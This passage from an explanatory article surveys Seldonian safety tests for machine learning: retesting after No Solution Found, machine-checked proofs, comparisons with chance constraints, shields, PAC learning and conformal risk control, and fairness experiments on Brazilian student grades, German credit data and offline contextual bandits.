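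*A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) describes an even tighter bound, which Gaffke had found independently years earlier. The bound's guarantee held in extensive simulations, but Learned-Miller and Thomas could prove it only for some distributions, including yes/no outcomes. Without a full proof, an algorithm that relied on this bound for other outcomes could not count as Seldonian.

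### Testing again after NSF

A user who gets NSF will be tempted to change a setting and try again. Even with new data for every attempt, the risk can add up to kδ over k attempts, as it does for a hospital that keeps retraining its classifier. Reusing the same held-back data can be even riskier, because the user can learn from each result and could, for example, adjust the solution to behave well in exactly the cases that caused harm. The proof would then no longer apply, because the held-back data would have influenced the candidate. *TAME* cites a method for improving prompts whose accuracy was 5 to 20 points higher on the data used to choose the prompts than on test data.

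*TAME* addresses this by revealing only whether each candidate passed, and by replacing the held-back data after a certain number of passes. This works especially well for a user who stops at the first pass. Every answer before then is NSF, so the user's next attempt can depend on the held-back records only through the fact that earlier candidates failed. The sequence of candidates is therefore in effect fixed in advance, and a user who plans up to k attempts can test each one with a failure probability of δ/k. In the worked example, allowing for ten attempts would raise the number of cases that Hoeffding's inequality requires from about 3,750 to about 6,600.

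This only works if the user sees nothing else. The Seldonian Toolkit can also print the bounds from a safety test. These bounds help a user understand an NSF, but anyone who uses them to design the next attempt needs new data to test it.

A user might instead keep the old data and add more until the candidate passes. An ordinary confidence bound is not valid here either, because it requires a sample size chosen in advance. Thomas and colleagues suggest confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at every sample size simultaneously.

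### When returning nothing does harm

NSF counts as safe by definition, even when doing nothing is dangerous. Suppose the existing treatment harms 8% of patients and the candidate in the worked example actually harms only 3%. With Hoeffding's inequality, the algorithm returns NSF. If patients then stay on the old treatment, about 50 more in every 1,000 are harmed than would have been on the new one. The algorithm has still satisfied its constraint, because δ limits only the chance of accepting a bad solution, not the chance of rejecting a good one.

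Part of the problem is the choice of constraint. If the user had required the new treatment to be no more harmful than the old one, and the 8% figure was well established, the bound of 6.9% would have been low enough. Comparing a solution with current practice is therefore often better than setting an absolute limit. But the test would still require evidence that the new solution is no more harmful, and a smaller improvement could easily fail for lack of data.

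Thomas and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement, under which an algorithm could return a solution unless the available data were enough to show with high confidence that it was unacceptable. The algorithm could then return a solution however little data it had. They do not recommend this requirement, because a lack of evidence that a solution is harmful is only weak evidence that it is safe.

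*Conformal Policy Control* instead makes an unsafe model usable by rejecting some of its outputs. This limits the model's average risk, even if another company trained the model. A Seldonian safety test could also certify a model trained elsewhere, since the proof does not depend on where a candidate comes from, but it could not fix a model that failed.

When the algorithm returns NSF, it also doesn't tell the user why. In the hiring example, an employer might ask for the two groups to have both similar average predictions and similar average errors. This is impossible because the groups' true aptitudes differ by 2 points on average, so if the average predictions are equal, the average errors must differ by 2 points. The algorithm should return NSF however much data it has, but an employer who didn't know the request was impossible might spend years collecting more. Thomas and colleagues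 list explaining NSF to users as an open problem.

### Machine-checked proofs

Even a sound method can fail because of a mistake in a proof or in the code. In *Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization*, Tristan, Tassarotti and colleagues (2020) point out that bugs can make an algorithm's guarantees meaningless, and that testing may not find them because learning algorithms behave randomly. Using Lean, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a proof), they formalised a standard textbook result about learning and found errors and missing details in several published explanations of it.

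The pseudocode that Thomas and colleagues printed for their Hoeffding-based regression algorithm contains a mistake that weakens the guarantee. The algorithm pairs people from the two groups and applies Hoeffding's inequality to the difference between their prediction errors. It sets b to the range of a single error, but the difference between two errors can span twice that range, so the margin is half as wide as it should be. With the correct margin, an unsafe solution would pass at most 2.5% of the time. With the printed one, the inequality guarantees only a limit of about 40%. The actual rate would usually be far lower because Hoeffding's margin is so conservative. Doubling b fixes the mistake.

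Yeager, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanizing Soundness of Off-Policy Evaluation*, used another proof assistant, HOL4, to check part of the method for policies. Safety tests for policies often use importance sampling, the same reweighting of old records that Chandak and colleagues use. Yeager and colleagues proved that the resulting estimate of a new policy's performance is correct on average. They also proved Hoeffding's inequality and combined the two results into a lower confidence bound on the new policy's expected score.

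Earlier proofs by hand treated discrete and continuous choices separately. The HOL4 proof also covers mixtures of the two, which occur in practice. For example, an insulin policy might add random variation to each dose but cap the variation for safety. Most doses then vary continuously within a range, but the lowest and highest doses each have a nonzero probability of being chosen.

The theorem requires that the old policy had some chance of taking any action the new one might take, that the reweighted scores have known limits, and that the records are independent. The work took about five person-months and 10,000 lines of code, and Yeager and colleagues report that it brought "no big surprises".

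UMass Amherst's *AI Safety Research* describes the result as covering some of the safety components of Seldonian reinforcement learning. The theorem starts from a fixed new policy, so it does not cover the data split or candidate selection. Yeager and colleagues left checking the software itself and proving tighter bounds, such as Maurer and Pontil's, for later.

Researchers have since formalised more of the underlying statistics. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) proves Hoeffding's inequality in Lean, along with McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to many quantities other than averages. It also describes work in a third proof assistant, Rocq, that includes Bernstein's inequality, which takes variance into account. But in February 2026, *AI4SLT* still described tools of this kind as "extremely undeveloped" in Lean.

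## How other guarantees compare

The Seldonian safety test is one of several mathematical ways to limit harm, some much older. These methods require different things from the user, and the probabilities in their guarantees don't always refer to the same event.

### Chance constraints

Chance constraints date from 1958. Charnes and Cooper developed them in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, published in 1959, as a tool for planning under uncertainty. The planner looks for the solution with the best objective, subject to

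Pr(g(θ, W) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − τ

Here W represents the conditions in which the solution will be used, such as next week's demand for blood at a hospital, and g is above zero when the outcome is unacceptable. Thomas and colleagues write δ in place of τ, but this number is a tolerance for how often harm occurs in use, whereas the Seldonian δ limits how often training returns a bad solution. A chance constraint has no equivalent of the Seldonian δ because it involves no training data.

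Chance-constrained programming needs no data because the user supplies the distribution of the random variable W. Suppose W is weekly demand for blood, and the user assumes it is normally distributed with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20. Under that assumption, ordering 133 units keeps the chance of a shortage at 5%. If the standard deviation is really 30, the same order leaves a chance of about 14%, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake.

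Later versions of chance-constrained programming require less knowledge of the distribution of W. With an ambiguous chance constraint, the user supplies a set of possible distributions, and the limit must hold for all of them. Scenario methods use samples of W. Thomas and colleagues object that these versions mostly require convex problems or particular families of distributions, and they knew of none that could handle their hiring example. Data-driven robust optimisation is closer to the Seldonian approach because it gives high-probability guarantees from data, but it works only for convex constraints and certain objectives.

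### Cost limits and shields

In constrained reinforcement learning, the user supplies a cost signal (a number the system receives after each action) and a limit on its expected total. The algorithm looks for the highest-reward policy that stays within the limit. Many methods do this by adjusting a penalty weight during training, and Safe RLHF applies the same idea to language models.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) argue in *RECREG* that this approach is often inappropriate where safety is critical, because it limits harm only in expectation and often lacks rigorous guarantees. They also criticise discounting, the usual practice of giving later events less weight. With a typical discount factor of 0.99 per step, an injury at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as one at the start.

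A shield checks each action before the system takes it, and replaces any that could lead to a violation with a safer one. The user defines violations with a formal rule. Classical shields also need a model of how the environment responds to actions. Designers usually make this model pessimistic, so these shields suit only well-understood environments or simple rules.

RECREG can work with less prior knowledge. It trains a task policy to maximise the reward and a backup policy to minimise the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. Before each action, the shield calculates the probability that the system would reach an unsafe state if it took that action and then followed the backup policy. If this probability is below the risk budget for the step, the system takes the action. Otherwise, it follows the backup policy. The budgets add up to no more than the user's overall limit, so a limit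 of 1% over a task of 100 steps allows an average of 0.01% per step.

The rule can also forbid a sequence of events, such as a robot entering a room before someone has switched off the machinery inside. The software tracks how much of the sequence has already happened.

The strength of RECREG's guarantee depends on what the designer knows about the environment. If the designer knows the exact probability of every outcome of every action, RECREG is safe from the beginning of training. It can instead estimate these probabilities from experience, which gives a statistical guarantee. It can also estimate the danger of each action directly, but then the only guarantee is that the estimates converge. These results cover problems with a finite number of states. Goodall and Belardinelli also outline a version for larger problems, whose guarantees depend on how well its neural network has learned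 the environment.

A shield can stop a robot from hitting someone during a particular run, which a limit on average harm cannot do. But it can only prevent harms that are visible within a run. In the hiring example, no single prediction creates the gap between the groups, so a shield has nothing to block.

### Guarantees that begin with enough data

In *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020), Chamon and Ribeiro study when a constraint that holds on the training data will also hold on new cases. They extend probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a standard theory of learning, to problems with constraints.

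Under Chamon and Ribeiro's definition, an algorithm can learn from a class of solutions if, for every margin of error, every δ and every distribution of the data, it can find a solution that meets two conditions with a probability of at least 1 − δ, given enough data. The solution must be within the margin of the best achievable objective, and it must exceed each limit by no more than the margin. Chamon and Ribeiro show that such solutions are no harder to obtain than in ordinary learning. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) builds on the same definition to study pointwise constraints, which apply to each input separately.

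Thomas and colleagues describe their guarantee as similar in spirit to a PAC guarantee, and in both the probability refers to the draw of the training data. A PAC guarantee also covers near-optimal performance, which a safety test does not. But the PAC guarantee applies only once there is enough data, and the amount needed depends on how many solutions the algorithm can choose from.

Suppose a user wants to be 95% confident that the true harm rate is no more than one percentage point above the measured rate. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 15,000 cases to establish this for one solution, and about 50,000 for 1,000 solutions at once. A safety test checks only one candidate, so it needs about 15,000 cases in addition to the training data. With too little data, a Seldonian algorithm returns NSF and its guarantee still holds, whereas the PAC guarantee doesn't apply.

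### Adjusting a finished model

Many users work with a model that someone else has trained, and can change only how they use its outputs. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) provides a method for them. For example, a model that labels photographs might give each possible label a probability, and the user picks a threshold above which labels appear. The user also chooses δ and a limit τ on the risk, such as the share of displayed labels that are wrong.

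The method lists possible thresholds and uses held-back data to test whether each one meets the limit. It corrects for the number of tests and returns every threshold that passes, if any do. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the returned thresholds meet the limit, so the user can pick whichever works best, even by using the same data again.

The correction prevents errors from building up when solutions are tested separately, a problem that Thomas and colleagues identified. The simplest version divides δ by the number of tests, which makes each test very strict when there are many settings. With 100 settings and a δ of 5%, each would have to pass at 0.05%. Alternatively, the user can fix the order of the tests in advance, starting with the setting that seems safest, and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the full δ. This method can return an unsafe setting only if the first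 unsafe one in the order passes its test, which happens with a probability of at most δ.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a weaker guarantee that needs less evidence. Their method chooses the least cautious setting for which

(m × L̄ + b) / (m + 1) ≤ τ

where L̄ is the average loss over m held-back cases and b is the largest possible loss. In effect, the formula adds one more case with the worst possible outcome. The expected loss on the next real case is then at most τ.

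To see why, suppose the next case were already in the data, making m + 1 cases, and the method chose the least cautious setting with an average loss of at most τ over all of them. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the next case is equally likely to be any of the m + 1, so its expected loss is at most τ. The real method doesn't have the next case and counts its loss as the largest possible, so it picks a setting at least as cautious. The limit therefore still holds, provided that extra caution never increases the loss.

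Some harms don't meet that condition. Showing more labels can only reduce the share of true labels that the model misses, but it can raise or lower the share of displayed labels that are wrong, depending on whether the added labels are correct. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, without the condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows that risk can still be controlled if the algorithm is stable, meaning that adding or removing one case hardly changes the result.

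*CARE* (2026) is a safety layer for AI-written medical summaries. It uses conformal risk control for invented statements, where one number sets the level of caution, and Learn then Test for omissions, where two numbers set it.

### High probability or on average?

Learn then Test and the Seldonian framework limit the probability that a randomly drawn training or calibration set leads to an unacceptable system. Conformal risk control limits the average harm across the systems that all such sets would produce, both acceptable and unacceptable. An algorithm can satisfy either guarantee without satisfying the other.

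Suppose 100 hospitals each train a system on their own data, with a 5% limit on harmful decisions and a δ of 5%.

- With one algorithm, 90 hospitals get a system that causes harm in 2% of cases, and ten get one that causes harm in 20%. The average is 3.8%, so the average guarantee holds. But 10% of the hospitals are over the limit, so the high-probability guarantee fails.
- With another algorithm, 96 hospitals get a harm rate of 4% and four get 50%. Only 4% of hospitals are over the limit, so the high-probability guarantee holds. But the average is about 5.8%, so the average guarantee fails.

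A user can convert a high-probability guarantee into a guarantee on the average, or the reverse, but the reverse requires a much stricter limit. A 4% limit on the harm rate with a δ of 1% ensures an average below 5%, even if every system that exceeds the limit has a harm rate of 100%. A guarantee on the average would need a limit of 0.25% or lower to ensure that at most 5% of systems exceed a 5% harm rate.

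Results from Angelopoulos and colleagues show how often a model can exceed a limit that it meets on average. They calibrated a model that marks polyps in gut images, with a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels it missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The guarantee held, but if the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits were over 10%. Some of this variation comes from measuring the miss rate on only 781 images. Still, a hospital that calibrated the model once would not have much better than an even chance of being within the limit.

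The average guarantee has the advantage of needing less evidence. For a yes/no harm with a 10% limit and 1,000 held-back cases, conformal risk control accepts an observed rate of up to 9.9%. A safety test with a δ of 5% accepts up to about 8.4% with the Clopper–Pearson bound, but only 6.1% with Hoeffding's inequality. Much of the apparent strictness of a high-probability guarantee therefore comes from using a loose bound.

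An average guarantee suits a company that calibrates hundreds of systems and is responsible for their total harm. It is less suitable for a single hospital, whose patients don't benefit from low harm rates elsewhere. Neither guarantee establishes whether a particular decision is safe for a particular patient.

### Conformal Policy Control

*Conformal Policy Control*, which Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues published in March 2026, extends conformal methods from thresholds to policies. The user has a safe policy, meaning only that its average harm is within the user's limit, τ, and wants to move towards a more effective but untested one. The user also supplies records of what happened under the safe policy and a measure of harm with a known maximum.

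The method blends the two policies. Let p₀(a) be the probability that the safe policy chooses action a, and p₁(a) the probability that the optimised policy does. The blend chooses a with a probability proportional to

min(p₁(a), β × p₀(a))

A very small β gives the safe policy and a very large one gives the optimised policy. The following invented example has three treatments, of which only C ever causes harm:

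| Treatment | Harm rate | Safe policy | Optimised policy | Blend at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 60% | 10% | 25% |
| B | 0% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 70% | 25% |
| Overall harm | | 2% | 14% | 5% |

With a limit of 5%, the best choice of β is 1, but the method must find it without knowing the harm rates. It reweights the records from the safe policy. At β = 1, the blend chooses C 2.5 times as often as the safe policy did, so each record of treatment C counts 2.5 times. As in conformal risk control, the method then adds an imaginary record with the worst possible harm, but gives it the largest possible weight. It starts from a very small β, raises it in steps, and stops before the weighted average harm exceeds the limit.

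The software can sample from the blend by drawing an action from the optimised policy and deciding at random whether to keep it. In the example, it would keep every A and B but only one C in seven on average, and draw again after each rejection. This takes extra computing time, but it works even when there are too many possible actions to list, as with protein sequences. A user can also change the limit without retraining either policy.

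The theorem limits the average harm to

τ + max(τ, b − τ) × s

where b is the largest possible harm and s measures how sensitive β is to the data, as the average relative change when one record replaces another. If τ is 20%, b is 1 and s is 0.01, the guaranteed limit is 20.8%. The theorem also assumes that the mix of cases stays the same and that the weights are exact. Exact weights take too long to compute, so the researchers approximate them in practice. By Thomas and colleagues' standard, this puts the software closer to a quasi-Seldonian algorithm than to a Seldonian one.

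The researchers report four experiments. The first tests their extension of conformal risk control, rather than the blending method, on medical answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo. The software removed claims with low confidence scores, and the harm was the share of the remaining claims that were false. Averaged over 25 random splits, this share stayed within every limit they tried. The software also kept at least as many true claims as Learn then Test did, and often many more. The comparison gave the new method an advantage, because Learn then Test was providing a stronger guarantee.

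The second experiment tested the blending method on a system that chose its own training examples from three data sets covering robot arms, aerofoils and healthcare use. The method held invalid choices to the 20% limit while prediction errors fell. In some cases the system predicted better than it did without any control.

In the third experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for test functions that imitate the design of biological molecules. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals became infeasible. With limits above 60%, the method slightly improved the best results, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. The fourth was a two-dimensional search problem with a limit of 40%. The blending method stayed well below the limit at all three settings tested, while a standard optimiser exceeded it.

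These experiments show that the method can enforce a limit, but not that it can prevent rare injuries. Limits of 20%, 40% or 60% make sense for wasted laboratory work, and three of the four experiments used artificial constraints. With a limit of one harm in 1,000, the imaginary record alone would exceed the limit unless there were at least 999 real records. For the same limit, a Seldonian test with a δ of 5% would need about 3,000 harmless cases.

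### Can a Seldonian algorithm control someone else's model?

Prinster and colleagues say the two approaches differ most in how they treat an unsafe model. Their method can make such a model safe to use. A Seldonian algorithm, they write, can certify the solution it returns but "cannot regulate an existing solution trained by some third-party algorithm".

This is true of the safety test by itself, which can only accept or reject a model.

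The claim is wrong about Seldonian algorithms in general, because the definition does not restrict what a solution can be. Suppose a hospital allows harmful errors in at most 5% of cases and buys a diagnostic model that makes them in 8%. The solution could be that model plus a rule for when to use it, such as having a doctor decide the cases in which the model is least confident. Candidate selection would choose the confidence cut-off using one part of the data, and the safety test would check the model and doctor together on the rest. If the rule lowered the rate of harmful errors to 3%, the solution would pass a Clopper–Pearson test on 1,000 cases about 94% of the time.

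Learn then Test already works this way. If g is the risk minus τ, its guarantee has the form of a behavioural constraint, and returning no threshold is equivalent to returning NSF. Prinster and colleagues used it in their medical experiment to filter the answers of a model that OpenAI had trained.

*Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (Joshi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works out which decisions to change when a user wants to keep as much of an existing system as possible. The best rule switches to a fallback in the cases where this most reduces the probability of harm. The guarantee holds on average and is exact only if the fallback never causes harm. A Seldonian algorithm could use the same rule to build its candidate and then apply a safety test to it.

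In practice, access to the model may matter more than the type of guarantee. Conformal Policy Control needs the probability that the model assigns to each action, which a company selling access to the model may not disclose. A cut-off needs only a confidence score, and a safety test needs only the model's outputs.

### Combining the methods

| Approach | What the user supplies | Guarantee | Main assumption | Suitable harms |
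|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seldonian safety test | g, δ and data | At most a share δ of trainings return an unacceptable solution | Held-back cases are independent and represent use | Rates, averages, gaps between groups |
| Chance constraint | Limit and distribution of conditions | Harm in use stays within a stated probability | The distribution is correct | Shortages and other planning failures |
| Constrained reinforcement learning | Cost signal and limit | Expected total cost stays within the limit | Training finds a policy that meets the limit | Costs that add up over a run |
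| Shielding | Rule for violations, often a model | Probability of a violation stays within the limit | The model or estimates are accurate | Unsafe states and sequences |
| PAC constrained learning | Limits and enough data | With probability 1 − δ, nearly optimal and nearly within the limits | The sample is large enough | Average losses |
| Learn then Test | Trained model, adjustable setting, limit and δ | With probability 1 − δ, every returned setting meets the limit | Held-back cases are independent and represent use | Error rates of many kinds |
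| Conformal risk control | Trained model, adjustable setting and limit | Average loss stays within the limit | More caution never increases the loss | Missed labels or tumour pixels |
| Conformal Policy Control | Two policies, records and limit | Average harm stays within the limit plus a stability term | The safe policy is safe and conditions stay the same | Harm from individual actions |

Many of these methods act at different stages, so a designer can use several in one system. For example, Chittepu and colleagues train a language model under a constraint and then apply a safety test.

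A shield also complements a safety test, because it can block dangerous individual actions while the test can limit rates of undesirable outcomes and gaps between groups. The designer should run the test with the shield switched on, because the shield changes what the system does.

A designer could also combine a safety test with the blending method, by choosing β on one part of the records and calculating a confidence bound on the rest. The user would then get a high-probability guarantee instead of an average one. If the test failed, the designer could try a more cautious blend and test it on new data. Blending also makes the bound easier to calculate, because it caps the weight of each record. In the treatment example, the largest weight is 2.5 for the blend and 7 for the optimised policy, and large weights make bounds on new policies wide.

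*Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (Zhou, Li and Zhu, 2026) addresses a separate question, how often to update a system. Its method schedules a series of updates in advance and limits the expected number that make performance worse. In its mathematical model, making this limit ten times as strict adds only a fixed amount to the waiting time between updates. However, the schedule relies on estimates from past training runs, and errors in these estimates could lead to more bad updates than the user allowed. A hospital could use such a schedule to decide when to consider a new model, and a safety test to decide whether to accept it.

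## Tests on recorded data: fairness in predictions about people

A proof can bound how often an algorithm returns an unacceptable solution, but it can't show that the algorithm will return anything useful from a realistic amount of data. Thomas and colleagues tested this in 2019 on the records of 43,303 university students in Brazil. The records gave each student's gender, scores on nine entrance exams, and grade point average (GPA) over the first three semesters, on a scale from 0 to 4. The algorithms predicted the GPA itself in one experiment and whether it would be at least 3.0 in the other.

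### Predicting grades

As in the résumé example, the researchers measured discrimination by the gap between the two groups' average errors. They set a limit of 0.05 grade points and a δ of 5%. The models could use the exam scores but not gender.

Three of the methods were standard: least-squares regression, a neural network with ten hidden units, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The researchers also ran a linear regression with a penalty on the gap. Their own algorithm was a linear regression with a safety test, which they ran with and without the penalty. It is quasi-Seldonian because the safety test uses Student's t-test.

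| Method | Size of the gap (grade points) |
|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.28 |
| Neural network | 0.27 |
| Random forest | 0.27 |
| Penalty only, weight 0.1 | 0.26 |
| Penalty only, weight 1 | 0.04 |
| Safety test, no penalty | 0.03 |
| Safety test and penalty, weight 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Safety test and penalty, weight 1 | 0.01 |

The three standard methods all gave predictions that were too low for women and too high for men. The neural network and the random forest can fit curved relationships, but this barely changed the gap.

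A penalty with a weight of 1 also kept the gap within the limit, but a weight of 0.1 barely reduced the gap. With the safety test, both weights gave acceptable results.

A linear model can close the gap without knowing anyone's gender, because the gap depends only on group averages:

gap = w · (x̄₁ − x̄₂) − (ȳ₁ − ȳ₂)

Here w is the list of nine exam weights, x̄₁ and x̄₂ are the average exam scores of women and men, and ȳ₁ and ȳ₂ are their average GPAs. The algorithm must find weights that make the predicted difference in average GPA between the groups match the real one to within 0.05. Many combinations of nine weights can do this, which probably explains why the mean squared error rose only slightly. Thomas and colleagues warn against reading the results as more accurate predictions for everyone.

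The experiment provides little evidence about the 5% failure probability, which concerns how often the algorithm would fail on fresh samples of students. The researchers removed one student, trained on the other 43,302, predicted the missing student's GPA, and repeated this for every student. The training sets were therefore almost identical, so the 43,303 runs provide little more evidence than one run. The algorithm returned a solution every time, so the constraint can be met with this much data.

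A fully Seldonian version based on Hoeffding's inequality would have returned No Solution Found (NSF), even if the gap had been zero. The safety test uses 80% of the records, which gives at most about 17,300 pairs of one woman and one man. If predictions and grades both lie between 0 and 4, the difference between two errors can span 16 points, and the margin is about 0.17. The algorithm would need at least 470,000 students to have any chance of passing.

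### Five definitions of fairness

For the second experiment, Thomas and colleagues turned the problem into a yes/no prediction and tried five definitions of fairness, one at a time. The definitions use three rates, which the researchers calculated separately for women (1) and men (2):

- P is the share of the group that the classifier predicts will do well, meaning a GPA of at least 3.0.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of students who did well among whom the classifier predicted otherwise.
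- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of students who did not do well but for whom the classifier predicted success.

The constraint functions, with the tolerances from the experiment, were:

- **Disparate impact:** g = 0.8 − min(P₁/P₂, P₂/P₁). This is the 80% rule.
- **Demographic parity:** g = |P₁ − P₂| − 0.15.
- **Equal opportunity:** g = |FNR₁ − FNR₂| − 0.2.
- **Predictive equality:** g = |FPR₁ − FPR₂| − 0.2.
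- **Equalized odds:** g = |FNR₁ − FNR₂| + |FPR₁ − FPR₂| − 0.35.

Of the five fairness definitions, only disparate impact and demographic parity do not depend on how the students actually performed. Thomas and colleagues chose the tolerances for illustration, and some are loose. For example, a classifier that overlooked 30% of the women who would do well but only 10% of such men would still satisfy the limit for equal opportunity.

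### Results against Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints

Thomas and colleagues tested a Seldonian classifier, a quasi-Seldonian one, several ordinary linear classifiers, and two fairness methods designed by other researchers, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints. Fairlearn, now an open-source library, lets the user set a tolerance for differences in rates. In 2019 its code covered demographic parity and equalized odds, so they used equalized odds as a stand-in for the other three definitions. Fairness Constraints targets disparate impact. The 80% rule is hard to optimise directly, so the method limits the covariance between gender and the model's predictions. No simple formula converts a limit on the covariance into a limit on the ratio used in the 80% rule.

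The researchers ran 250 trials for each training set size. In each trial, they drew a training set at random, trained the classifiers, and measured their fairness and accuracy on a larger set of other students.

Both Seldonian classifiers kept their failure rates below 5% for all five fairness definitions and every training set size. The ordinary classifiers usually broke the limits regardless of how much data they had. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, which do not hold back data to check their results, satisfied some limits but not others. Failures on definitions a method was not designed for should not count against it, but each method also often returned unfair classifiers from small training sets under a definition it was designed for (demographic parity for Fairlearn, disparate impact for Fairness Constraints).

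The Seldonian classifiers had low failure rates, but with little data they often returned No Solution Found (NSF), which does not count as a failure, and some of the solutions they did return had low accuracy. With enough data they consistently returned solutions, and these were about as accurate as those of the best alternatives, which were often unfair.

A low failure rate means little without the accuracy figures, because a useless classifier can satisfy all five definitions. For example, a classifier that predicts success for every student has the same P, FNR and FPR in both groups.

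The 250 trials test δ much better than the regression experiment did. An algorithm with a true failure rate of 5% would typically show a rate between 2% and 8% in 250 trials, so the fact that the observed rates stayed below 5% throughout suggests that the true rates were lower than the limit. However, the largest training sets overlapped heavily because they all came from the same 43,303 students.

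### A later rerun

In Seldonian ML's *Tutorial E*, the group behind the framework repeated the classification experiment with newer software and 50 trials for each data size. The only Seldonian algorithm it tested was the quasi-Seldonian one. It also left out Fairness Constraints and set the demographic parity limit at 0.2 instead of 0.15. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm was again the only method that satisfied the limits at every data size, and it needed slightly less data than in 2019.

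The results for Fairlearn changed more. The 2019 version never reached the best accuracy, but version 0.7.0 came close to it with almost any amount of data. Version 0.7.0 still broke the fairness limits, and with most amounts of data it was highly likely to break the one on disparate impact. The rerun therefore supports the claim that the safety test prevents violations, but it also shows that Fairlearn's low accuracy in 2019 was a weakness of an early release.

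Fairlearn has developed further since then. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical decision tools before deployment, used version 0.13. No independent group appears to have repeated the student experiments, so the comparison is evidence only about the version of Fairlearn tested at the time.

### RobinHood: decisions with partial records

The student records show how everyone performed, regardless of what a classifier would have predicted. Many organisations have less complete records. For example, a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Researchers model such one-step decisions as a *contextual bandit*, in which the algorithm receives some facts about a person, chooses an action, and observes the reward for that action only.

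Metevier, Giguere and colleagues (2019), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*, extended the Seldonian method to these problems. Their algorithm, RobinHood, learns a policy from records of past decisions. It reweights the records to estimate how a new policy would have performed, and runs a safety test on data that was not used to select the candidate policy. Users can choose an existing definition of fairness or write their own.

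The researchers tested it on three problems.

**Tutoring.** Metevier and colleagues invented an arithmetic operation and recruited people to learn it. To combine 16 and 4, you divide 16 by 10, round up to 2, and multiply by 4 to get 8. Each person read a tutorial and answered ten questions. One tutorial deliberately taught the correct rule to men and a wrong one to women. The data for the version with three tutorials came from 1,403 women and 1,178 men, and the researchers reweighted the data to imitate a population that was 80% male. In such a population, a policy that maximises the average score can still fail most women. Another version, with two tutorials and equal proportions of men and women, used data from 1,988 people.

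**Loans.** The researchers used a public data set of 1,000 people in Germany classified as good or bad credit risks. In one test, the approval rates for men and women could differ by at most 0.23. The standard algorithms soon satisfied this limit too, even without a safety test, because the most rewarding policies happened to be fair by this definition. RobinHood's rewards approached theirs as the training set grew, so its safety test eventually reduced rewards only slightly.

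**Reoffending.** The third problem used data on criminal defendants that the news organisation ProPublica had released, with constraints on differences between racial groups.

In all three, RobinHood found policies that satisfied the constraints and earned rewards competitive with those of other algorithms. Its advantage was greatest with limited data. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (2019), one reviewer noticed that the other algorithms' failure rates approached RobinHood's as the training sets grew.

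Metevier and colleagues also proved that the probability of RobinHood returning NSF instead of a solution falls to zero as the amount of data grows, provided that some policy satisfies the constraint by some margin and a few technical conditions hold. The theorem does not specify how much data is needed, and the same reviewer considered the existence of a fair policy a strong assumption.

Being able to write new definitions of fairness is useful when equal outcomes are impossible. Suppose a money-management course aims to raise people's incomes in Maryland and Mississippi. In 2015 the average income was about $76,000 in Maryland and $41,000 in Mississippi, and no course could close that gap. Instead of requiring equal incomes, a user could require the average in each state to be within $500 of the highest average that any available course could achieve there.

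To test this, the algorithm needs an upper bound on the result of the best course, without knowing which course is best. It can calculate an upper bound for every course and take the highest. The highest bound can be too low only if the bound for the truly best course is too low, which happens with a probability of at most δ. Errors therefore don't accumulate across the courses, although they do when an algorithm tests many solutions separately.

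### Small data sets and newer methods

The German credit data cover only 1,000 people, which leaves researchers few for measuring failure rates. Seldonian ML's *Tutorial D* treats the 1,000 people as the whole population. It draws 50 new data sets from them, allowing repeats, trains on each, and checks every solution against the original 1,000. This gives a reasonable estimate of the failure rate, but only for that artificial population. If the 1,000 people are unusual, every resampled data set will be unusual in the same way.

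Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, object that RobinHood is hard to use on large data sets with many variables because its search method treats the problem as a black box. They add that its high-probability guarantee may make it too conservative. Their example is a system that decides when to remind patients to collect prescriptions. Women in the data collected theirs more often than men, and a policy that maximised only collections widened the difference.

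Guo and colleagues limit the difference with penalty weights that adjust during training. They report smaller differences with competitive overall performance on synthetic problems and the reminder data. They prove that training converges, which is a weaker guarantee than RobinHood's because it does not limit the chance that the policy will exceed the tolerance for new patients.

Their objection to the search is sound but applies only to candidate selection. The rerun of the student experiment already used a form of gradient descent, and a designer could use the method of Guo and colleagues to choose a candidate and then test it. The complaint about conservatism is harder to answer, because the low solution rates on small data sets in 2019 came from the test itself.

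*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) extends the guarantee to models that other people train. Its algorithm transforms the data so that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every model that uses the transformed data will meet the fairness limit, whatever it predicts. The paper demonstrates the method on Adult, a standard data set for fairness research.

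### When definitions conflict

Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men will earn a GPA of at least 3.0. A perfect classifier predicts success for exactly these students. It makes no errors, so it satisfies equal opportunity, predictive equality and equalized odds. But its rates of positive predictions for women and men differ by 0.2, which exceeds the demographic parity limit of 0.15, and their ratio is 0.67, which is below the 0.8 required by the 80% rule.

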